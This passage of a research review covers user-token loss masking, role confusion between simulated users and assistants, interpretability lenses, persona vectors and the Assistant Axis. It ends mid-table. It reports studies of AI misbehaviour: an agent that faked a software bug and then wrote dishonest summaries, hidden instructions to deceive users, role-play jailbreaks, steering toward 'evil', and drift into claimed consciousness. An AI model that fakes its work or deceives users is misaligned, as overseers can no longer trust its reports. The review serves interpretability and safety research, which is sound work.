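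These models wrote under the assistant label with an instruction to play a customer, so their assigned role conflicted with their usual one. A model generating a user turn writes under the user label instead. Naous and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they prompted assistants to play users, and the assistants returned to their usual role in 20% to 60% of conversations.

When a model playing a customer starts selling, it may be copying its partner, or it may be returning to the Assistant's usual behaviour, since sellers serve customers. The results lean towards the second explanation because customers echoed their partners more often than sellers did, while simple imitation should affect both. However, the researchers tested 22 customer configurations and only three seller configurations, so the comparison isn't balanced.

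Echoing usually began late, at the seventh or eighth turn on average. Telling the customer that the hotel's profits weren't its concern did not eliminate echoing. Requiring the GPT and Claude models to state their role in every reply reduced their echoing rate to about 9%.

The labels on the conversation history also strongly affect role confusion. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compared two ways of showing a pair of models their earlier messages: a standard transcript with fixed speaker labels, and a transcript relabelled for each model so that its own messages appeared as "self" and the other model's as "partner". Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the relabelled one. The weights were the same in both conditions, so much of this role confusion comes from unclear labelling rather than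 a lasting change in the model's character.

### Masking, later training or unfamiliar input?

Masking alone can't explain these failures, since chat models can write good opening requests and masked fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-2B much better at writing as the user. Masking may still contribute. Chatterjee and colleagues found that masked models gave users' prompts a lower probability than their base models did. If training doesn't reward good predictions of users, nothing directly prevents that skill from declining when the weights change for other reasons.

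The type of conversation in the training data probably matters at least as much as the loss mask. A model trained mostly on single questions and answers rarely sees a user respond to a reply, whether or not the loss includes the user's words, so it would make sense for the model to treat a second user turn as the start of a new conversation. Adding user-token loss to that data would give the model more practice at writing opening requests but almost none at writing follow-ups. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept single-turn data as a possible cause, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the developers' post-training data.

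Reinforcement learning may help explain the form of these failures. When gpt-oss checks its answer's format in a user turn, or Qwen 3 starts reasoning aloud, the text resembles the private reasoning that developers often encourage with reinforcement learning. This would fit G. and Lindsey's finding that OLMo-3's extra certainty about its own text spread beyond the assistant label during the later stages of training. But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at writing user turns. Training Qwen3.5-2B with a reward that depended on how a conversation developed raised its follow-up rate on all four tests and slightly improved its maths.

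Models that don't write like a user may still have the ability to do so. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B write requests for 100 tasks, without telling it to act as a user. When they pushed its internal activity along the direction they had found for the user role, a judge's average rating for how much the requests resembled a real user's rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The requests scored lower when they instead asked the model to write like a user. The rating covered only brevity, informality and how quickly the writer gave details. A strong push also made simulated students express doubt far more often than real ones. Without any push, activity along this direction weakened as conversations went on, which might help explain why echoing tends to start late.

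Unfamiliar input has the best direct support, because changing the input alone can greatly change what a model writes. Clearer speaker labels eliminated echoing in Luo and Laban's experiment, and a cut-off answer raised GLM-4.7's follow-up rate from 1% to 55%. But unfamiliar input doesn't always make a model write as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it treated them as a line in a programming file and continued the file, much as a base model might. Unfamiliar input also can't explain the coin toss on its own, since the base model had no post-training on chats and still gave roughly even odds.

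## What does the model compute while it reads the user's message?

In ordinary use, a person writes the user's turn and the model only reads it, but the network does as much calculation on each of the user's tokens as on each of its own. A loss mask changes what training rewards in that calculation, so the mask could affect the Assistant even if the model never writes as the user.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a post-trained model may use its activity on the user's tokens to represent the Assistant's thoughts, because it no longer needs to predict the user's next token. If so, training the model to predict user tokens would leave less capacity for representing those thoughts.

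### Two uses for one calculation

At each token, the network builds up a vector, or list of numbers, layer by layer. It uses the final version to predict the next token, and a mechanism called attention lets it use earlier versions when it processes later tokens. At the word "is" in "my pain is gone", the network can therefore work towards predicting "gone" and also compute something that will help with the reply.

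Training adjusts the vector h at a user token according to both:

∂L/∂h = ∂L_assistant/∂h + λ · ∂L_user/∂h

The first term rewards anything in h that improves later replies. The second rewards predicting the rest of the user's text, and it disappears when the developer masks that text (λ = 0). Masking leaves almost no training signal for the last layer's output vector, because attention never uses that vector and its only use is to predict the next token.

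However, the first term is present for any value of λ, so unmasked training also rewards preparing a reply while reading the user's message. Masking frees capacity for this only if preparing replies and predicting user turns compete for the same capacity.

### Reading words from an internal state

To see what a network represents in its middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens. They nudge the vector at one token and measure how the final vectors change at that token and every later one. They then average the result over 1,000 samples of general text:

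J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over samples and positions, with t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token they nudge and t′ is a token where they measure the effect. To read a vector h from that layer, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The model normally uses the matrix W_U to turn a final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranked list of words that this internal state, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so relies on the middle layers encoding words the same way the last layer does.

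When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so it had been using the component the lens found.

States on user tokens can also affect the reply much later. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activity, then added the "lightning" component throughout the user's turn. The model didn't mention lightning in its reply until it named the thought. The same method worked for most of the 100 concepts they tried.

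### A dangerous dose

Gurnee and colleagues then compared a post-trained Claude model with its base model. In one prompt, the user says they have taken Tylenol and that all their pain is gone. The dose is either a standard 1,000 mg or a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg.

At the word "is", well before the user asks for anything, the post-trained model's top words included "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the base model seemed to be modelling the user at this point, and the warning words appeared in the base model only once its reply began.

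Three small sets of prompts tested whether this was a general pattern.

| Set | Prompts | What the user does | Words that count as a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 9 | Mentions a recent loss while asking something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
| Danger | 10 | Describes a hazard without noticing it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
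| Withheld answer | 7 | Asks the model to think of an item but not reveal it yet | The answer the model goes on to give |

During the reply, these words ranked at the top in both models, which shows that the lens can find these concepts in both. While the models were reading the user's message, the words ranked at or near the top in the post-trained model but usually lower in the base model.

The pattern is consistent, but it comes from 26 prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke a reaction. The lens also produces a loose set of words and doesn't show whose reaction they represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found earlier that a model uses the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or someone else. "Grief" on a user token could therefore be the user's grief. The overdose is a clearer case because the user seems unaware of any danger.

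The withheld answers avoid the problem of choosing words, but a post-trained model's answers may be easier to predict than a base model's. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models tend to be much more certain of their own text. If a base model is equally likely to output "tiger" or "otter", there is no single answer for the lens to detect early.

Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that post-trained models store information about their upcoming replies on user tokens more than base models do. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looks for features of the whole reply, such as its length, in the internal state that produces the reply's first token. Even a masked model has to prepare a reply at that point, so this test can't show what happens in the middle of a user's message.

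Planning doesn't start with post-training either. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on 13 tasks that the tuned model solved by planning ahead. The base model solved seven of them, and it often planned too.

### Playing someone else

The post-trained model also showed signs of tracking departures from its usual character. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. They gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifts from Claude's normal behaviour.

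"Disclaimer" and "fictional" were often among the lens's top ten words at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They weren't in the top ten when the instructions identified the assistant as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. None of the transcripts contained the word "disclaimer", so the model wasn't copying it from them.

The researchers suggest that the model flags the upcoming reply as something it wouldn't normally say. It may also have learned in post-training to add disclaimers to fiction, which would make it more likely to say the word. Either way, the model seems to keep a habit of the Assistant while it plays someone else.

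Two other tests gave similar results. When the researchers made the model begin a reply by choosing an option it had rejected, the word "BUT" became prominent inside the network, although the model then argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they told it not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the lens's top five in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model.

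These results are evidence that freed capacity is not the whole explanation. The signals appear at the start of the assistant's turn or during it, where the loss is not masked and the model still has to predict the next token. Post-training can evidently add the Assistant's reactions without freeing capacity for them, and it may do the same on user tokens.

The Assistant may not be equally present throughout the user's message, either. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an internal feature associated with something like ChatGPT's default tone. It is most active on the token that opens the assistant's message, and only slightly active on the word "you" in the user's message. But a feature for tone might well activate mainly at the start of the reply even if the model assesses danger while reading the user's message.

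### Does spare capacity explain it?

Post-training changes the data, the objective and the network's weights all at once, so a change other than masking the user's turns may be enough to explain what the model computes while reading them. In pre-training, someone who mentions taking a painkiller might go on writing for pages, and any answer might be a stranger's joke. In chat training, a helpful reply nearly always follows, so it is useful to start preparing one early, whether or not the user's turns are masked.

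The same network can also represent different things while reading a passage, depending on what its reply requires. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it before the passage to predict the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When they instead asked for the next word's part of speech, the lens showed "adjective" or a related word at three points in the passage.

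It also isn't clear that preparing a reply competes with predicting the user. The researchers call the states that the lens can read the J-space. It holds roughly 25 concepts at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. When they suppressed its contents, the model still wrote fluently but lost most of its ability to reason in several steps. Much of the processing that predicts a user's next word is probably automatic, like fluent writing, so giving up that prediction might free little of the J-space.

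Another experiment measured competition more directly by having the model keep two things in mind while it copied a sentence. With two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the second appeared at 46% of the tokens where the first did, close to the 53% in a shuffled control. With a concept and a sum, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. A simple reaction such as "dangerous" might therefore occur alongside a prediction about the user, but working out an answer might displace that prediction.

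The best support for the idea that masking frees capacity comes from outside this study. Chatterjee and colleagues found that masked models became worse at predicting users. We would expect this if the network had put that capacity to another use, but also if the skill had merely decayed.

An essay from Eleos AI Research, *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, treats the painkiller result as a possible case of "resource monopolization". The network would still write passable user messages, unlike in the coin-toss experiment, but its computation would go toward the Assistant's next reply. The essay notes that no one has explored how robust the result is. It also raises the reverse question of whether the model prepares for the user's next message while writing as the Assistant. If the mask matters, an unmasked model should do this more than a masked one.

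### What the user says next

User-token loss might change the network's state during a reply even if capacity isn't scarce. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted partly finished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with relevant ethical principles, computing the loss only on those answers. Then they tested it on tasks without these interruptions.

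In one test, the model had to write a progress summary after an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the lens before the model wrote anything. Suppressing 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, suppression reversed only part of the improvement.

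Training a model on what follows a passage can change its internal state during the passage, and also its behaviour. The user's next message follows the assistant's reply, so learning to predict "that's wrong" or "perfect, thanks" might lead the model to represent those reactions while it is still writing the reply. This would be an internal version of what Zeng and colleagues trained their assistant to do explicitly.

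That inference is a fairly large leap, because the reflections were the Assistant's own words and all pushed in one direction, while users' reactions are varied and often unrelated to the quality of the reply. But it gives a reason to expect user-token loss to have a larger effect on conversations with several turns than on single questions and answers.

### Checks on other models

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication of the lens results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses. The tests with multilingual text and typing errors worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the experimenters made a mistake. On questions that need two steps of recall, swapping the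 final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so the lens may not have isolated the intermediate step.

Nanda accepts that the lens finds something like a working memory, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. He recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. The replication didn't include the comparison of user tokens in base and post-trained models, and no one else appears to have published such a comparison.

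A smaller test supports applying the lens to base models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, used the lens on the base version of Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the lens's top word in three of the middle layers.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives independent evidence that judgements can appear during reading. When the researchers gave an unmodified model a false statement, words related to falsity appeared in the lens well above their usual rate. The results were similar when the model was only reading the prompt. These findings don't show whether post-training produced those judgements.

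*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in open models, the lens picks out slowly changing features linked to the output better than other linear methods do. An assessment of danger that lasts from the middle of a message until the reply would be such a feature. But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens's signal comes mostly from effects on nearby tokens, so the lens could miss plans for a distant reply in either model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the lens mainly handles concepts with single-token names and works best in only some layers.

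### A comparison that would isolate the mask

A direct test would compare two copies of one open base model, one trained with user turns masked and one trained without masking, using the same controls as the experiment proposed earlier. Researchers would choose the reaction words in advance, fit a lens to each copy, and run larger versions of the three prompt sets.

If the freed-capacity hypothesis is right, the Assistant's reactions should rank lower on user tokens in the unmasked copy, and words about what the user will say next should rank higher. If the reactions are equally strong in both copies, chat training itself is the more likely cause. The control trained on unrelated text would show whether any extra prediction task has the same effect.

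Fitting the lens would take little extra compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that fitting it on ten text samples works almost as well as using 1,000, and Nanda's group fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four samples and eight GPUs.

The researchers would also need to suppress the early reactions on user tokens and check whether the reply changed. In the original comparison, the base model gave similar replies even though it usually didn't show these reactions until it began to write. The mask could therefore change how early the network represents danger or sympathy without changing what the Assistant says.

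## How would a change in persona be measured inside the model?

Persona vectors give a score for how sycophantic or how human a model has become. Each vector is a direction in the network's activity that tracks a character trait. If training with loss on user tokens changes the Assistant, the activity behind its replies may move along one of these vectors. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes more likely, but it doesn't score traits.

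### Turning a trait into a number

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Lambert, their method needs only a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge model checks the answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies the method to a small Llama model. It kept a reply to a trait-inducing prompt only if the judge scored it above 50 out of 100, and a reply to the opposite prompt only if it scored below 50.

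For each remaining reply, the researchers average the network's activity at one layer over all the reply's tokens. The persona vector v is the difference between the two groups:

v = mean activity (replies with the trait) − mean activity (replies without it)

Real activity vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer had only two. Two sycophantic replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two candid replies give (0, −1) and (2, −3), with a mean of (1, −2). The persona vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5. To score a new reply with activity h, the researchers project it onto v:

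s = h · v / |v|

A neutral reply at (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. If fine-tuning moves the model's average reply to (3, 2), the score rises to 3.4. If fine-tuning moves it to (2.8, 0.4) instead, the score is still 2, even though the activity has moved a distance of 1. Almost any training changes the activity, and the projection measures only the part of that change along the trait direction.

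The researchers can also steer the model by adding αv, a multiple of v, to its activity as it writes. With α = 0.5, the neutral reply moves to (3.5, 3) and its score rises to 4.5. Steering tests whether the direction affects the trait or merely correlates with it. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", a model steered with α = 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice, and with α = 2.5 it writes extreme and harmful content. Lambert also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who made ten vectors for personality traits. For nine of the vectors, the measured trait rose almost exactly in proportion to α.

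### Vectors made from replies

Most of this method concerns the model's replies. The main exception is a projection at the last token before the reply, which predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. In a chat, that token is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so this projection isn't taken on the user's own words either. A direction that represents sycophancy while the model writes a reply may represent something else while it reads a user's message.

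*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares a model's activity on prompts without replies, before and after fine-tuning. It uses both the activity at the last prompt token and the average over the whole prompt. Averaging can capture information spread through the text, but it can also dilute a signal. The same comparison would work on user turns.

It is harder to make a vector for speaking as a human, because telling the Assistant to play one may produce a vector for the Assistant pretending. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal features when it spoke as the Assistant, played an assigned persona, or wrote a character in a story. The Assistant's core features were present in the assigned personas but missing from the story characters. Researchers could therefore make a second vector from stories or real people's messages and check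 whether it gives the same result as the first.

They would also need to use the same set of vectors for every model they compare. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the vectors instead of the models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that these vectors can be extracted from a base model. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be cruel or sycophantic, and asked what Alex would do. In OLMo-3 7B, the first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from base checkpoints still steered the finished chat model.

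However, steering can succeed even when the vectors differ considerably. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their versions from the end of pre-training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A vector that steers two models in the same way may still measure one of them less accurately.

### Does movement along a vector track behaviour?

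*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in a model's internal activity track its behaviour during fine-tuning. The researchers trained four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on several datasets, some of which contained dangerous advice. Every ten steps, they measured the models' internal activity and how often their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The final test used 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous by the behavioural measure.

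| Measure of movement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona vector, linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven trait directions, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The single vector has a good AUROC but raises many false alarms. Seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, do better than the single vector only with flexible methods that can pick up combinations of movements, such as a random forest. The best version mostly detected the change as it happened, raising the alarm in 16 of 24 dangerous runs at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold.

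Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In a space of seven traits, training on the harmless answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, and Qwen 65% as far. Yet at most 0.46% of the models' answers were misaligned after training on harmless answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous ones. A model trained on user turns could therefore move a long way along a persona vector without behaving much differently, so tests of user-token loss need careful controls.

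These results mainly concern harmful behaviour. The seven directions also predicted a broader safety score that covers all seven traits, explaining 83% of its variation. But Nghiem and colleagues caution against treating each direction as a separate measure of its own trait, so a researcher who found movement along the sycophancy direction would also need to test for sycophantic behaviour.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a shift towards one trait. A teacher model with a prompt that induced the trait wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them. The student's activity moved steadily towards the teacher's vector for that trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt instead, the similarity between the student's activity and the vector stayed at about 0.1, so the shift is unlikely to have come from training on numbers in general.

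*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how training can resemble steering. LoRA's added weights can learn to add the same vector b to the model's activations at every token. If b = αv, where v is the steering vector and α its scale, the trained model behaves as if someone were steering it in every conversation.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that training a 32B model on insecure code moved it along the persona direction with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning on the same data. Nghiem and colleagues, however, trained smaller models on dangerous data and found that the two methods moved them in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91. The models and data differ too much to show which result is typical. For now, a lack of movement along the persona direction can't rule out a change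 in persona.

### Predicting a shift from the training data

Persona vectors can also help to screen data before training. For each example, researchers calculate how far its activity differs from the model's own along v:

projection difference = s(training reply) − s(the model's own reply)

In the two-number example, a training reply at (4, 3) scores 4.8. If the model's own reply to the same prompt scores 2, the difference is 2.8, so training on many such replies should make the model more sycophantic. Lambert says the method flags examples that ordinary content filters miss.

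To apply this to user turns, researchers could compare a real user's message with the message the model would have written under the user label. The difference should predict how training changes the model's simulated users. No one has tested whether it also predicts a change in the Assistant. Such a test would help show whether the model represents the trait along the same direction for both speakers.

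### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector for sycophancy follows one trait, while the Assistant Axis measures how far the model's overall persona is from its default. To find it, Lu and colleagues had three chat models play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost. With five system prompts and 240 questions, each role produced 1,200 replies. After a judge removed replies that didn't express the role, the researchers averaged the activity over the rest, and did the same for replies in the model's usual character. The axis is the difference:

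v_axis = mean activity (default Assistant) − mean activity (all fully played roles)

The axis closely matches the main way in which the roles differ, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an independent version, made using the Chen method with only five contrasting roles, that had a cosine of 0.831 with the published axis. But the direction varied between languages. The average cosine with the English vector was 0.918 for high-resource languages and 0.713 for low-resource languages. A multilingual dataset such as WildChat would need separate measurements for each language.

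Much of the axis seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-play replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the chat model. When they steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models' completions of "My job is to" more often described helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose.

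Steering chat models away from the Assistant end of the axis can change what they say they are. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three models to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on non-human identities and Llama gave human and non-human ones about equally often. A low score on the axis therefore doesn't show that a model has adopted a human identity, and researchers would have to ask the model what it is.

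### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues also tracked where three chat models sat on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. All three stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most after messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its own experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

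For each model, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture meaning, and used these to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

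But the latest message also reflects the rest of the conversation. A user who describes their hands shaking in a pottery class has probably been talking about distress for several turns. If each message resembles the last, the predicted position barely changes, and most of the remaining movement will look like noise. The regression shows that user text is closely related to the persona, but it can't separate the effect of one message from that of the whole conversation.

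Harmful replies are more likely when a model drifts away from the Assistant. When the first turn asked a model to play a role and the second made a harmful request, the first reply's distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine the character, since angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant but demons give more harmful answers.

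To test whether the position causes the harm, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activity could fall along the axis. They call this activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If the score falls below τ, the method adds exactly enough of v to bring it back to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. With the best settings, this reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as about 50%. The researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the effect may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

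### Temporary and lasting shifts

The models' weights stayed the same throughout these conversations. A distressed user changed the network's activity, which changed its replies, but a new conversation would start from the usual position. Training changes the weights, so its effects appear even in conversations with people who wrote none of the training text.

Let s(model, c) be a model's average score on its replies in conversation c. The two kinds of shift are then

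temporary shift = s(model, distressed user) − s(model, neutral user)

lasting shift from user-token loss = s(unmasked model, c) − s(masked model, c)

The second formula compares the unmasked model with the masked model because masked training also changes the weights and includes the users' messages as input. Comparing the unmasked model with its base would mix the effect of predicting users with the effect of becoming a chat model.

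Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin help show where a temporary shift is stored. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In the first, they applied capping only to the assistant's tokens. The scores on those tokens stayed near the Assistant end, while the scores on the user's tokens hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that during user turns, the axis represents the user, largely independently of the persona active in the replies.

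In the second experiment, they edited the stored activity that attention retrieves from earlier tokens, changing it by about 15% along the axis and only at the assistant's tokens. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 other questions, the average rating of its drift fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9. The model's own earlier replies therefore help to maintain the drift, but their stored activity is lost when the conversation ends.

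Both results are preliminary and come from one model and one conversation. In the first, it is also unclear whether the scores on user tokens describe the user or just the topic. Either way, user-token loss would probably change those scores, because it directly trains how the model represents users. That change would be little evidence about the Assistant, so measurements on the assistant's tokens are more important.

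User-token loss could also change how far a model drifts from the Assistant persona during a conversation, even if its starting persona stays the same. Practice at predicting distressed users might make the model drift further when a user is distressed, or might make it better at keeping the user's distress separate from its own role. Researchers could test this by giving the same distressing conversations to models trained with and without user-token loss and comparing their temporary shifts.

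### A proposed experiment

Existing tools can measure the lasting shift. The proposal here is to train copies of one open base model on the same conversations in the same order, with λ set to 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The total weight on the assistant's tokens would be the same in every copy.

Users' traits and the Assistant's traits would have to vary independently. Otherwise, if rude users always received rude replies, the Assistant could have learned rudeness from its own text. Rudeness is a good first trait because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a vector for it already works in base OLMo-3. The conversations would come in four versions:

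| | Polite replies | Rude replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite users** | No rudeness in the data | Rudeness only in the assistant's turns |
| **Rude users** | Rudeness only in the user's turns | Rudeness in both |

The case of rude users and polite replies is the main test of carry-over. Training four versions at five values of λ, with three random seeds each, would produce 60 models, the number that Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained. A second set of conversations would use the autobiographical users described earlier, with replies that contain nothing about what the Assistant is.

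A simple calculation suggests what carry-over would look like. Suppose training could only add one amount of rudeness, b, to every token, whoever is speaking. Predicting the rude users works best at b = u, and writing the polite replies works best at b = 0. If the errors grow with the square of the distance from these values, training minimises

A · b² + λU · (b − u)²

where U and A are the numbers of user and assistant tokens. The minimum is at

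b = u · λU / (λU + A)

The fraction is the user's share of the loss, calculated earlier. At λ = 1, the Assistant would pick up 90% of the users' rudeness in the example with a long article and a short summary, but only 10% in the one with a short question and a full answer. A real network can use the speaker labels to add rudeness only to the user's tokens, so the Assistant would probably pick up less. If the roles stay fully separate, the Assistant's score should be the same at every λ.

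After training, the researchers would take three kinds of measurement.

- **Projections.** They would take the trait vectors from the base model and the Assistant Axis from a λ = 0 copy trained on polite conversations, then use the same vectors for every model. They would score each model's own replies and also a fixed set of replies that every model reads. If only the scores on its own replies changed, the model might simply be choosing different words. A change on the fixed replies would show that it represents the same text differently.
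- **Self-description.** Under the assistant label, they would ask each model the questions about itself proposed earlier for user language models. A judge would sort the answers into AI, human and other identities. The same questions under the user label would show whether the model still keeps the two speakers apart.
- **Behaviour.** They would test rudeness, sycophancy and role confusion under both labels, including whether the model writes as the user before or after closing the assistant's turn. Besides the bland and revealing messages suggested earlier, the tests would include the kinds of distressing conversation that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' models.

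The experiment would also need the earlier control, a masked model trained on unrelated text as well. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show 24 traits and measured how each affected the others. The typical effect on another trait was about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended one. Qwen3.5-9B also moved towards its base model whichever trait it was learning. Without the control, researchers might mistake this general drift for an effect of learning to predict users.

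Some of these side effects may matter in their own right. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. If training on user tokens made the Assistant describe itself as human, its other traits might change too, even ones that users never showed.

A rise in rudeness on the assistant's tokens wouldn't fully show how it got there. Lambert describes a technique that could help, in which researchers add a persona vector during training so that the model can fit the data without learning to move in that direction. They could add the rudeness vector while an unmasked model learns from rude users, then remove it for testing. If the Assistant stayed polite, this would support the explanation that rudeness normally spreads from the user to the Assistant through a shared direction.

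The researchers would then give every copy the same preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and repeat all the measurements. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective only at the preference-training stage. If the copies differed after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference training, user-token loss would matter for research on fine-tuned models but have little effect on the assistants people use.

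## Do traits learned from other speakers' text carry over to the assistant?

Researchers have changed how an assistant behaves by training models on text the assistant didn't write, including articles about AI and stories about people. Unlike most of this text, user turns are seldom about the assistant, and the chat template marks them as someone else's words. Whether a trait can carry over from user to assistant depends on how much those two differences matter.

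### Descriptions of AI systems

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports the Pangolin experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model learned a chatbot's habit from descriptions alone. Pangolin was one of seven invented chatbots with different habits, such as giving a country's calling code.

Repeating the same description 300 times had almost no effect. GPT-3 175B showed the right habit in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it did so in 17%. So a description can change how a model plays a character, but in these models the effect was weak and depended on training with many wordings of the same fact.

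A second experiment is relevant to users' contradictory remarks about the assistant. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and examples elsewhere in the data showed that one source was right more often. When that source was right 75% of the time, the model repeated its description in 92% of tests. An assistant's own polite replies might similarly outweigh users' complaints that it is rude. However, the researchers tested only which description the model recalled, not how it then behaved.

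In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI on a much larger scale. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

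| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, topics in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other topics | After post-training, topics in the synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
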